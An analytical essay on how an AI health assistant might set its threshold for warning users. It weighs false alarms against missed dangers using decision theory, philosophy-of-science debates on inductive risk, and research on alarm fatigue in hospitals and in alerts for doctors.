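Suppose two advisers each serve 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in real danger. Adviser A catches 90% of the dangers and gives false alarms to 5% of the people who are safe, so about 15% of its warnings are right (90 of 585). Adviser B catches 99% of the dangers but gives false alarms to 30% of the safe people, so only about 3% of its warnings are right. Assume users heed 80% of A's warnings. The table shows what happens as the share of B's warnings they heed varies.

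| Adviser | Warnings heeded | Dangers averted | False alarms obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 72 | 396 |
| B | 100% | 99 | 2,970 |
| B | 75% | 74 | 2,228 |
| B | 50% | 50 | 1,485 |

Adviser B prevents fewer dangers than adviser A if users heed less than about 73% of B's warnings. At 50%, B also sends nearly four times as many people on needless trips, so choosing it can't be justified, however much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At 75%, B prevents only about two more dangers than A and raises about 1,830 more false alarms, so choosing it makes sense only if a miss is more than 800 times as bad as a false alarm. If users heeded every warning from both advisers, a miss would need to be only 275 times as bad.

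The heeding rates are invented, and the model assumes that people ignore true and false warnings equally often. People may be better than that at telling them apart. A parent who can see that her child is getting worse will probably take the child in whatever she thinks of the assistant, and if users mostly ignore only the false warnings, B's extra alarms do much less damage. But users may also stop asking the assistant altogether, and then they lose its correct reassurance as well as its warnings. Paté-Cornell, in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, points out that people may switch off a fire alarm that is too sensitive.

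Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, work out how likely a danger should be before an adviser warns of it, if the adviser knows that false alarms make people less likely to listen. They start with Aesop's shepherd boy. If answering a cry costs the villagers $60 of work and a wolf would take $600 worth of sheep, the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%. Up to 90% of his warnings could then be false, but in the fable the villagers stop coming once about two-thirds of his cries have been false.

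In their simplest case, forecasts of every probability from 0 to 100% are equally common, and the share of users who heed a warning equals the threshold t. An adviser who warns at 10% gets a 10% response, and one who warns only at 90% gets a 90% response. The dangers that fall above the threshold are a share 1 − t² of the total, so the share averted is

(1 − t²) × t

At a threshold of 10%, the adviser catches 99% of dangers but averts only 9.9% of them. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, where it catches two-thirds of dangers and averts 38%. That holds even when protective action costs almost nothing, although the ordinary formula would then recommend warning at the slightest chance of danger. Britain's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that such a high figure could be justified because people don't heed every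 warning.

Real users may be more patient. Roulston and Smith also try a gentler curve, with about 40% of users heeding an adviser who warns at 1% and 79% heeding one who warns at 30%. If protection costs 1% of the loss it prevents, the best threshold is then about 30%, and raising it from 1% to that level cuts the average cost by more than half. But the gain drops below 5% when users are very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are rare, because these users respond only to near-certainty, which the forecaster can seldom offer. An assistant judging a rare infection from a few typed sentences may well be in that position. Asking better questions would then help more than raising the threshold. Roulston and Smith also concede that nobody understands the curve's shape well.

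Users learn from past warnings, so the best threshold depends on the adviser's whole record. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) includes people's memory of earlier alerts in a method for comparing warning systems. Roulston and Smith note that the best threshold will change over time if recent false alarms affect whether people heed a warning. In the flood-warning model from *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022), a community's trust rises by a fixed amount after each correct warning and falls by fixed amounts after each false alarm and each miss. If a miss lowered trust by as much as a correct warning raised it, adviser A could keep such a community's trust steady only if a correct warning raised trust about six times as much as a false alarm lowered it. For adviser B, the ratio would have to be about thirty.

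Suppose another false alarm would make the midnight parent five percentage points less likely to act on a correct warning the next time her child is in danger. If a missed danger is as bad as 20 wasted nights, that adds the equivalent of one wasted night to the false alarm. This doubles its harm and raises the risk at which the assistant should warn her from 4.8% to 9.1%. One mistake might barely affect the trust of another parent whose last few warnings all proved right, so her threshold would stay close to 4.8%. If both children had the same symptoms and the same 5% risk, the assistant should then warn the second parent but not the first.

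Correct warnings may use up attention too. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) distinguishes people who respond less because they have seen an algorithm make mistakes from people who have reached the limit of how many recommendations they can act on. Greater accuracy would lead the first group to respond more, but the second group would need fewer warnings even if every one were correct.

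### Whether a fuller count settles the matter

Defenders of alarm can acknowledge all these harms, since the formula already has a term for them. If counting them lowered the ratio of harm from a missed danger to harm from a false alarm from 20:1 to 5:1, the threshold for raising an alarm would still be only 17%, so the assistant should still lean toward alarm.

Defenders of leaning toward alarm can also object that critics count the hidden harms of false alarms but not those of missed dangers. Paté-Cornell lists loss of trust as a consequence of both, and a parent whose assistant reassured her about a child with meningitis is unlikely to consult it again. Late treatment can also take more hospital time than a needless check.

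The Korean case is open to a similar reply. Missing most of these tumours would not have harmed the patient, and a warning only exposed her to surgery. With accurate figures, the formula would have favoured not scanning. People went wrong by treating a harmless tumour as if it were deadly, which is no reason to be less alarmed about meningitis. This reply is sound as far as it goes, but critics can fairly answer that it supports their point, because the ratio of harm from a missed danger to harm from a false alarm was lower than it looked.

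Defenders of leaning toward alarm say that when people stop heeding warnings, the fault often lies in how they judge those warnings. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers call a boy an alarmist because no wolf appeared, although he had told them that a wolf was unlikely. Agencies may be able to avoid some of the damage by explaining their false alarms. Mackie (2023) advises this in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, because people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as readily to the next warning. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much false alarms reduce heeding.

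Still, an adviser has to deal with users as they are, which makes it harder to put the costs "in the ratio." The ordinary method fixes the cost of a false alarm and then derives the threshold for warning. But if users' willingness to heed warnings depends on how often the adviser warns, that cost also depends on the threshold, so the adviser has to work out both together. The best threshold can then rise above 50%, as it does in Roulston and Smith's simplest case. Whether it does for real users depends on how steeply their response falls as warnings become more frequent, which can't be determined by calculation alone.

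The two sides may also disagree about whether to count harm to people other than the user. A family's visit can delay a stranger's care, and a false alarm given to one user may lead others to distrust the assistant. An assistant that counted those harms would sometimes tell a parent to stay at home when her own interests favoured going in. A health service may think that reasonable, since it has to care for everyone in the waiting room. But a parent who asks about her child probably assumes that the answer concerns only that child, and she would have good reason to object if nobody had told her otherwise.

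## The case for stating the risk and letting the user set the trade-off

Some people think the user should pick the threshold for alarm, although supporters and critics of leaning toward alarm both assume that the adviser picks it. The parent knows less about fevers than the assistant does, but more about how a night in a waiting room would affect her family. On this view, the assistant should tell her how likely a serious infection is and let her weigh the risk of missing one against the risk of a false alarm. Philosophers of science had much the same argument in the 1950s about whether scientists should decide how much evidence is enough or only report how strong it is.

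### Who decides how bad an error would be

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid judging how bad a mistake would be. Their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, and since no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on what happens if they are wrong. Someone who certifies that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison needs to be surer than someone who certifies a batch of belt buckles. By the same reasoning, an assistant that tells a parent "it's only a virus" has decided that the remaining chance of something worse is acceptable.

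Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is rather than accept it. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The vaccine could be safe enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single verdict works for both. Applying the stricter standard to both would give the vet the wrong answer. Jeffrey wanted the scientist to tell them the probability that the vaccine is safe and let each weigh the consequences of being wrong.

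An assistant with one very low threshold for warnings treats every user as if they had as much to lose as the doctor. Jeffrey also allowed the scientist to make a separate decision for each use. A textbook writer can't do that, but an assistant talks to one person at a time and can ask what that person stands to lose.

Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he conceded that this was one of the strongest objections to his view. For an adviser, the objection is less serious than it sounds, because a small error in the estimate rarely changes the right choice and does little harm when it does. Saying 5% when the truth is 30% would lead far more people to the wrong choice, so the assistant's estimate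 still needs to be roughly right.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, revived Rudner's side by pointing out that experts make consequential choices long before they have a probability to report. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats the pollutant dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers three times and found very different numbers of animals with tumours.

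| Daily dose per kg | 1978, original study | 1980, for the US environmental regulator | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 nanogram | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 nanograms | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 nanograms | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The seven pathologists who did the 1990 count couldn't agree on every slide, so they voted. Douglas argues that anyone classifying a borderline slide should consider the harm each mistake would do. Calling a cancer harmless could lead to regulation that is too weak, and calling a harmless growth cancerous could lead to regulation that is too strict.

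An assistant faces borderline cases too. If a parent writes that her daughter is "a bit floppy", the assistant has to decide whether that means tired or limp before it can estimate the risk. Douglas's argument suggests that it should consider the harm of missing a danger when it decides. But simply assuming the worse meaning would inflate the estimate. It would do better to tell the parent about the uncertainty, perhaps by putting the risk at 5% if the child is only sleepy and 30% if she is limp when lifted, so that the parent can check.

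Stating the risk still requires some judgement from the adviser, because it can't list every doubtful reading and has to choose which ones to mention. Douglas points out that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, and she thinks this makes scientists partly responsible for the foreseeable results of their errors. A parent who hears "5%" from a confident assistant is unlikely to ask how it estimated that figure.

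### The same symptoms and different right answers

Suppose two adults have the same chest discomfort, and each has a 2% chance of an emergency that needs treatment tonight. One has good insurance and lives ten minutes from a hospital. The other has no insurance and lives three hours away. Both would consider a missed emergency as bad as losing $60,000. The figures below are invented, and the cost of a needless trip includes the bill, the travel and the lost time.

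| | Insured, ten minutes away | Uninsured, three hours away |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless trip | $300 | $3,000 |
| Cost ratio | 200:1 | 20:1 |
| Warning threshold | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Average cost of going tonight | $294 | $2,940 |
| Average cost of staying home | $1,200 | $1,200 |

The first person should go in and the second should stay home, though the assistant's estimate is the same for both. On average, the second person would lose $1,740 if the assistant sent everyone in, and the first would lose $906 if it kept everyone at home.

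Distance can also make a miss worse, because someone who lives three hours away can't get help quickly if the pain becomes severe overnight. If that tripled the harm of a miss to $180,000, the second person's ratio would rise to 60:1 and the threshold would fall to 1.6%, so this person should go too. An assistant that knew only that the user lived far from a hospital couldn't tell which way to adjust its advice. It would need to ask what the trip would cost and how the person would get help if the pain got worse.

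Advice that keeps uninsured people at home more often is uncomfortable, because they may value their health as much as insured people do and simply have less money. The assistant can look for a cheaper way to check the symptoms, such as a nurse's phone line, before treating the bill as a reason to wait.

### What people do with a percentage

Jeffrey's division of labour helps only if people can use the probability they are given. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested this with 304 students who played the manager of a company that de-iced a town's roads. On each of 120 winter days, they could pay $1,000 for salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting therefore saved $5,000 on a freezing night and wasted $1,000 on a mild one, which makes the cost ratio 5:1 and the threshold for salting about a 17% chance of freezing.

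Every student saw a forecast temperature. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw the percentage chance of freezing, and a third saw that chance as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group also saw a recommendation from a computer that followed the 17% rule exactly. Students could win small cash prizes for good decisions.

Compared with the best possible strategy, students who saw only a temperature lost an average of $330 a day. Those who also saw a percentage lost $223, and those who saw days out of 100 lost $205. They also trusted the forecasts more. Students with the computer's advice lost $293, not significantly less than without advice, even though obeying it would have reduced their loss to zero. In a second experiment with 169 students, LeClerc explained the reasoning behind the advice, but this didn't improve trust or reduce losses.

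LeClerc suspects that people disregard advice based on someone else's tolerance for risk. That would be a good reason to give them probabilities, but in the game everyone faced the same costs and the computer's threshold was right for all of them. The benefit also appeared only among students who began with fairly accurate forecasts, with the format making no significant difference among those who began with poor ones.

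The percentages worked worst at low probabilities, where an assistant would need them most. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw percentages failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only a temperature. Students in the percentage group who described a cutoff put it at about 31% on average, which would be right only if a miss were 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Of the 155 students who saw probabilities in either form, only two described working out a cutoff from the costs. Many people probably read "20%" as "it won't happen", and a parent could read "5%" the same way and stay at home when her own values favour going in.

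Adding advice to the probability may not fix this. In LeClerc's third experiment, 178 students saw either a temperature alone or a probability with the computer's recommendation. The second group made better decisions overall but still left the roads unsalted on low-risk days about as often as the first. LeClerc and Joslyn's earlier summary of the three experiments, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (2011), reported that the combination did no better than the probability alone.

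The form of a number also affects how people respond to it. LeClerc describes a study in which people rated a cancer that "kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people" as riskier than one that "kills 24.14 out of 100 people", though the second is nearly twice as deadly. Words are no more reliable, since people take "probable" to mean anything from about 50% to 95%. In another road-salting experiment, with 294 students, LeClerc told some of them how many times more likely extreme cold was than usual. Those students took more precautions on the one night when extreme cold was a serious threat, but on the other nights they made worse decisions than students who saw percentages.

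An assistant that gives only the number therefore still influences the choice. It can reduce this influence by describing both errors in the same terms. For the feverish child, it might say that out of 100 children like her, about 5 have a serious infection and 95 would make the trip for nothing. It could also do the arithmetic that nearly all of LeClerc's students skipped, and ask whether the parent would accept 19 wasted nights to catch one infection.

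Even then, some users will benefit less than others. Grounds, in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, found that people who were better with numbers tended to make better decisions in similar tasks. Good results from LeClerc's students in a weather game also don't show that a parent with a sick child would use an assistant's estimate well. The students had 120 attempts and saw the result after each one, while the parent has one attempt and the assistant's stated probability may be poorly calibrated.

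### Graded warnings and conditional advice

An adviser can also use several levels of warning to show how likely a danger is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed this for machine alarms in 1988, hoping that operators would respond more to likely dangers and less to unlikely ones. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested the idea on 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students decided which of 100 containers to repair while calculating orders for chemicals. Thirty of the containers were faulty. Every version of the alarm flagged 68 containers, but the versions differed in how much information they gave about each one.

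| Alarm | Signal | Signals that were right | Containers students repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students whose alarm had more levels made fewer wrong decisions, but only because they made fewer needless repairs. They missed about as many faulty containers as before. In the three-level version, about half of the faulty containers that the alarm flagged got only a yellow signal, and students ignored most of those signals.

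That was sensible in this experiment, where a missed fault and a needless repair each carried a two-point penalty, so a signal that is right 29% of the time isn't worth acting on. But a parent who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm would be making a big mistake if she ignored a 29% chance of serious infection. If an assistant labels that risk "yellow" or "moderate", she may think she can do nothing. It would be safer for each level to include an action and a deadline, such as "go now" or "call your doctor when the surgery opens".

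Additional alarm levels may not help much if users treat some of them alike. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey later suggested that people may treat a four-level alarm as if it had two levels, merging the lower two and the upper two. Colcombe, in a dissertation on cockpit traffic alerts, found that a lower warning threshold made people worse at their other tasks, and that a three-level alert didn't make up for this.

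Conditional advice gives the user something to look for instead of a probability to interpret. The assistant might tell the parent to keep the child at home but go immediately if she becomes hard to wake. Suppose her chance of serious infection is 5%, and 80% of seriously ill children show such a sign early enough for a trip at that point to prevent the harm. Suppose 10% of the other children show it too. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the average cost of this advice is

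(0.05 × 0.20 × 20) + (0.95 × 0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.30

The conditional advice is far better than going now (0.95) or simply waiting (1.00), because the parent can use the sign to help tell the two kinds of case apart. It would still be better than going now even if only 15% of ill children showed the sign in time.

At 100:1, the same conditional advice has an expected loss of about 1.10, so going now is better. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the sign appeared in time in at least 83% of ill children and the parent was awake to see it. Conditional advice therefore works best for dangers that develop slowly and give a clear sign. It is a poor choice when the first sign may come too late or when the person who should watch for it is alone and asleep.

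### When to ask and what to assume

Asking users how much worse they consider a missed danger than a false alarm takes time, which they may not have in an emergency. But the assistant needs to ask only when the answer could change its advice. Suppose nearly all users consider a missed danger between 5 and 200 times as bad as a false alarm, so the probability at which they would want a warning lies between 0.5% and 16.7%. Someone whose symptoms suggest a 40% chance of a heart attack should get the warning at once, because asking about insurance wouldn't change the advice and the delay might do harm. Someone with a 0.1% chance can stay at home. If the chance is between 0.5% and 16.7%, one or two questions may be worth asking, as long as a short delay is safe.

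The assistant should ask about the user's circumstances. Few people can say how much worse a missed danger would be for them than a false alarm, but most can say how far away the hospital is, what the visit would cost and whether someone could drive them later. The assistant can use the answers to set a threshold for raising the alarm. A clinic that deploys an assistant can also state its priorities in plain language beforehand, as Yamin, Kelly and colleagues recommend, though models may not follow such instructions faithfully.

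Many users won't answer a question about how to weigh the risks, or will want advice first. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues favour a default that puts safety first and is stated openly, which works better if the user can change it. If a parent asks about a feverish child, the assistant might write: "I'd take her in tonight. The chance of a serious infection is about 1 in 20, and I'm assuming the trip is fairly easy for you. If it isn't, I'd like to know, because that could change my advice." The recommendation comes first in case the parent reads no further, and the chance of infection is given separately from the assumption about the trip.

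The default still matters because it decides the outcome for everyone who doesn't change it. In the chest discomfort example, sending everyone to the hospital is the better default only if more than about two thirds of users resemble the insured person who lives near it. If half resemble the uninsured person three hours away, telling people to stay at home does less harm on average, assuming a miss is equally bad for both. A safety-first default therefore suits some groups of users better than others. An assistant has a default even if the company never deliberately chose one, and Rudner warned that leaving such value decisions unexamined puts them "out of control".

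Jeffrey's example also doesn't settle whose losses should count when the person choosing isn't the one in danger. The parent loses the night, but the child suffers if the infection goes untreated. An assistant can take the parent's word that the drive is long and the bill would be hard to pay, but it has much less reason to let her decide that missing a case of meningitis would be only twice as bad as wasting a night.

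## Whether people stop heeding an adviser that often warns without cause

Suppose the midnight parent has driven to the hospital twice on an assistant's advice, and both times a doctor found an ordinary virus. If she would go just as readily a third time, the objection that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings is much weaker. Researchers usually use "alarm fatigue" to mean that people respond less after exposure to many alarms, and "cry-wolf effect" to mean that they respond less because earlier alarms proved false. Most measurements of these effects come from hospital staff, students in laboratories and people who live where tornadoes strike, and hardly any come from users of AI assistants.

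### Nurses and bedside monitors

*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) repeats a common estimate that 80–99% of alarms in hospital units are false or clinically insignificant. A false alarm misreports the patient's condition, for example when toothbrushing registers as a dangerous heart rhythm. An insignificant alarm is accurate but requires no action.

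Patient monitors in intensive care often give false alarms, as well as true alarms that need no response. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 461 adults in five intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms about heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

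The 80–99% estimate fits intensive care better than other wards. Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, found that from under 1% to 26% of alarms needed attention or treatment in adult intensive care, compared with 20% to 36% on general adult wards.

These figures show that nurses have reason to ignore alarms, but not that they do. Of the 24 observational studies in the review, only two compared the number of alarms with how fast nurses responded. In one, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to those with the fewest. The number of false alarms made no detectable difference, so the nurses may have been slower only because they had more to do.

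The other study is more worrying. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They then compared these times with the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had called for no action.

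| Unit | Needless alarms in past two hours | Time to answer half of the alarms | Time to answer three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes |
| General ward | 0–29 | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| General ward | 30–79 | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
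| General ward | 80 or more | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

In intensive care, nurses responded steadily more slowly as needless alarms accumulated. The pattern was less clear on the ward. After 80 or more needless alarms, nurses there answered half of new alarms slightly faster than usual but left a quarter for nearly an hour or longer. That finding rests on only 58 alarms, which may have come from very few children.

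The delays are consistent with alarm fatigue, but some of them may have been sensible. Only 1% of the alarms on the ward needed any action, and a nurse who had already checked a restless baby several times had good reason to expect another loose sensor. The sample was also too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. Both may matter, since Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports later research in which response times also varied with how ill the child was, the number of nurses per patient and how long the nurse had been working.

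A federal investigation concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to a patient's death at a prestigious American medical centre, in a case publicised in 2010. Drew and colleagues report that the patient's monitor repeatedly sounded alarms for a low heart rate before the heart stopped, and that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Such cases show that the danger is real, but we can't tell from them how common it is.

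Much of the remaining research consists of asking nurses how they feel about alarms. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. Researchers most often measured it with questionnaires. They observed behaviour or took direct measurements in six studies and used laboratory tasks in only two. A nurse can be tired of alarms and still answer them, so a high score on a questionnaire is weak evidence that patients are in danger.

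### Doctors who dismiss drug alerts

Electronic prescribing software may warn a doctor about an allergy, a risky drug combination or an unsuitable dose, but the doctor can usually override the alert. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled the research on alerts about drug combinations and found an override rate of 79.8%. Doctors should override alerts that are wrong or irrelevant to the patient, so a high override rate alone doesn't prove alert fatigue, though people often cite such figures as proof.

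Someone has to go back through the records to judge whether overrides were right. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. One of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, shows how little can be learned from the override rate alone. The last column below is the share of alerts that doctors overrode multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers thought inappropriate.

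| Subject of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | All alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48% |
| Drug combination | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |

Doctors overrode alerts about allergies and kidney function almost equally often, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney ones. A hospital that looked only at override rates would see the same problem with both and might make both kinds of alert rarer, which would be a mistake for the kidney alerts.

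Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that doctors who were simply tired of alerts would override all kinds at similar rates. If the rates differ, doctors may instead be misjudging which alerts matter, and explaining the danger more clearly could help more than reducing the number of alerts. The rates differed considerably in Nanji's study, though doctors may have been both tired and selective.

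Appropriate overrides don't rule out alert fatigue either, because a doctor who dismissed every allergy alert unread would still have been right most of the time. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that 55% of surveyed physicians admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them, even though 76% found alerts helpful. The hospital then removed about 13,000 less important alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. The removed alerts had apparently done little good, but the prescriptions also showed no sign that doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

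Hospitals sometimes report that override rates fall after they remove irrelevant alerts, but this can happen even if staff are no less fatigued. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a case in which the rate among pharmacists fell from 93% to 86%. The same drop would occur if pharmacists overrode 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital deleted 50 that they always overrode. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without treating any alert differently.

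Better evidence of fatigue would show that the same people respond less over time to the same kind of useful alert. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue this way, as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. Only one of the 22 reviews they examined had defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy.

### More alerts and repeated alerts

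Ancker and colleagues tried to find out whether people ignore alerts because they have too much to read and too little time to pick out what matters, or because they grow used to a particular alert and gradually stop noticing it. They examined three and a half years of records from 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about care such as vaccinations and tests, along with almost 1,000 drug alerts.

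In one study, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. If the extra reminders caused this fall, going from one reminder per visit to two would raise the total number accepted by 40% (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). A third would add only a little more (3 × 0.49 = 1.47), and a fourth would reduce the total (4 × 0.343 = 1.37). The typical clinician in the study already received 3.2 reminders per visit.

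The cause is uncertain, however, because the study compared different clinicians and did not vary the number of reminders. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had sicker patients with more urgent problems than an overdue vaccination. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which fits poorly with the idea of overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this result reflects some unmeasured difference between the clinicians' patients.

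About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the same reminder about the same patient that year. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five percentage points by which the share of repeats rose. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its repeats, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it the first time. This looks more like clinicians keeping to a decision they saw no new reason to change than like exhaustion.

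The study found little sign that clinicians responded less to a reminder as they got used to it. Only six new reminders had enough data to follow over time, and responses to just one of them peaked early and then declined. That reminder was for flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. In an earlier study by Embi and Leonard, however, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Those alerts served the researchers more than the patient being seen, which may be why doctors lost interest.

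Well-chosen alerts can keep people's attention for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* tracked warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 60% of these alerts in both 2020 and 2024, with small rises in between. They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but about 96% otherwise. They seem to have been using what they knew about the patient, and knowing that a patient has tolerated a drug is a fair reason to discount a warning about it.

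Even an alert that people usually ignore can be worth giving. In *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, software suggested diagnoses that seemed to be missing from patients' records. Clinicians who saw the alert added the diagnosis in 22.1% of cases, 9.6 times the 2.3% rate among those who didn't see it. Judging whether a warning helps therefore requires knowing what people would have done without it, which an override rate doesn't measure.

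### Acting on an alarm and relaxing without one

Laboratory experiments can vary the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported experiments in which he threatened volunteers with electric shocks and then cancelled the threat. When he threatened them again, they showed weaker bodily signs of fear. A false alarm can therefore weaken the response to the next one, although fear isn't the same as action.

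Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted volunteers at a demanding task with alarms of varying reliability. About nine in ten volunteers roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. Fernandes and colleagues cite a similar claim that nurses who believe 10% of alarms are true respond to about 10% of them.

Matching, or answering alarms only as often as they prove true, is a poor strategy when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If one alarm in ten is true and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, people should answer every alarm, because the 10% chance of danger is well above the 4.8% at which answering becomes worthwhile. Someone who answers a random tenth of the alarms will miss about nine in ten real dangers. But the damage depends on which alarms people ignore, and people who can check the danger for themselves don't choose at random.

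Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while also watching for failures, when a gauge left its safe range. Some had no alarm, some had a perfect alarm, and the others had one of two alarms that were right 60% of the time. One of these caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

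With the alarm that sounded too often, 56% of warnings were true. Students agreed with 93% of the true warnings and 35% of the false ones, so they acted on about 67% of all warnings, not far from matching the share that were true. They ignored very few real failures because they could read the gauge, but they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no alarm. Students whose alarm missed most failures did better than those with frequent false alarms, and not significantly worse than those with no alarm.

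These results depend on the engineer Joachim Meyer's distinction between two ways of trusting an alarm: compliance, which is acting when it sounds, and reliance, which is relaxing when it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. A parent who has made many needless trips should therefore doubt the advice "go now" but has no obvious reason to doubt "this can wait".

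Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms reduced both compliance (responding when the alarm sounds) and reliance (trusting it when it is silent). The alarm that sounded too often never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. They kept checking the gauge anyway, and they tracked a moving target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm. Misses seemed to reduce only reliance.

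In that experiment each unreliable alarm made only one kind of error. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested alarms that made both kinds. Sixty students searched blurred pictures for the digit 3, after a red signal suggested it was there or a green signal suggested it wasn't. For two of the groups, green was right 90% of the time. The group whose red signal was right 95% of the time gave green some weight, but the group whose red signal was right only 75% of the time gave it no detectable weight. Changing the accuracy of green had no clear effect on how students responded to red.

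The reason is uncertain. The students saw both signals and learned after each picture whether they had been right, which counts against the explanation that people notice false alarms more readily than misses. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler suggest that people may fear causing a miss, so any doubt about the system makes them check for themselves. They also cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger increase in false alarms. False alarms may therefore reduce people's response to warnings less than the cry-wolf story suggests, and their trust in reassurance more.

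That would be a serious problem for an assistant, because much of its usefulness lies in telling people with harmless symptoms that they can stay at home. If frequent false alarms make the parent asking at midnight doubt reassurance too, she may go to the hospital whatever the assistant advises. She would miss fewer dangers that way, but the assistant would no longer be helping her decide.

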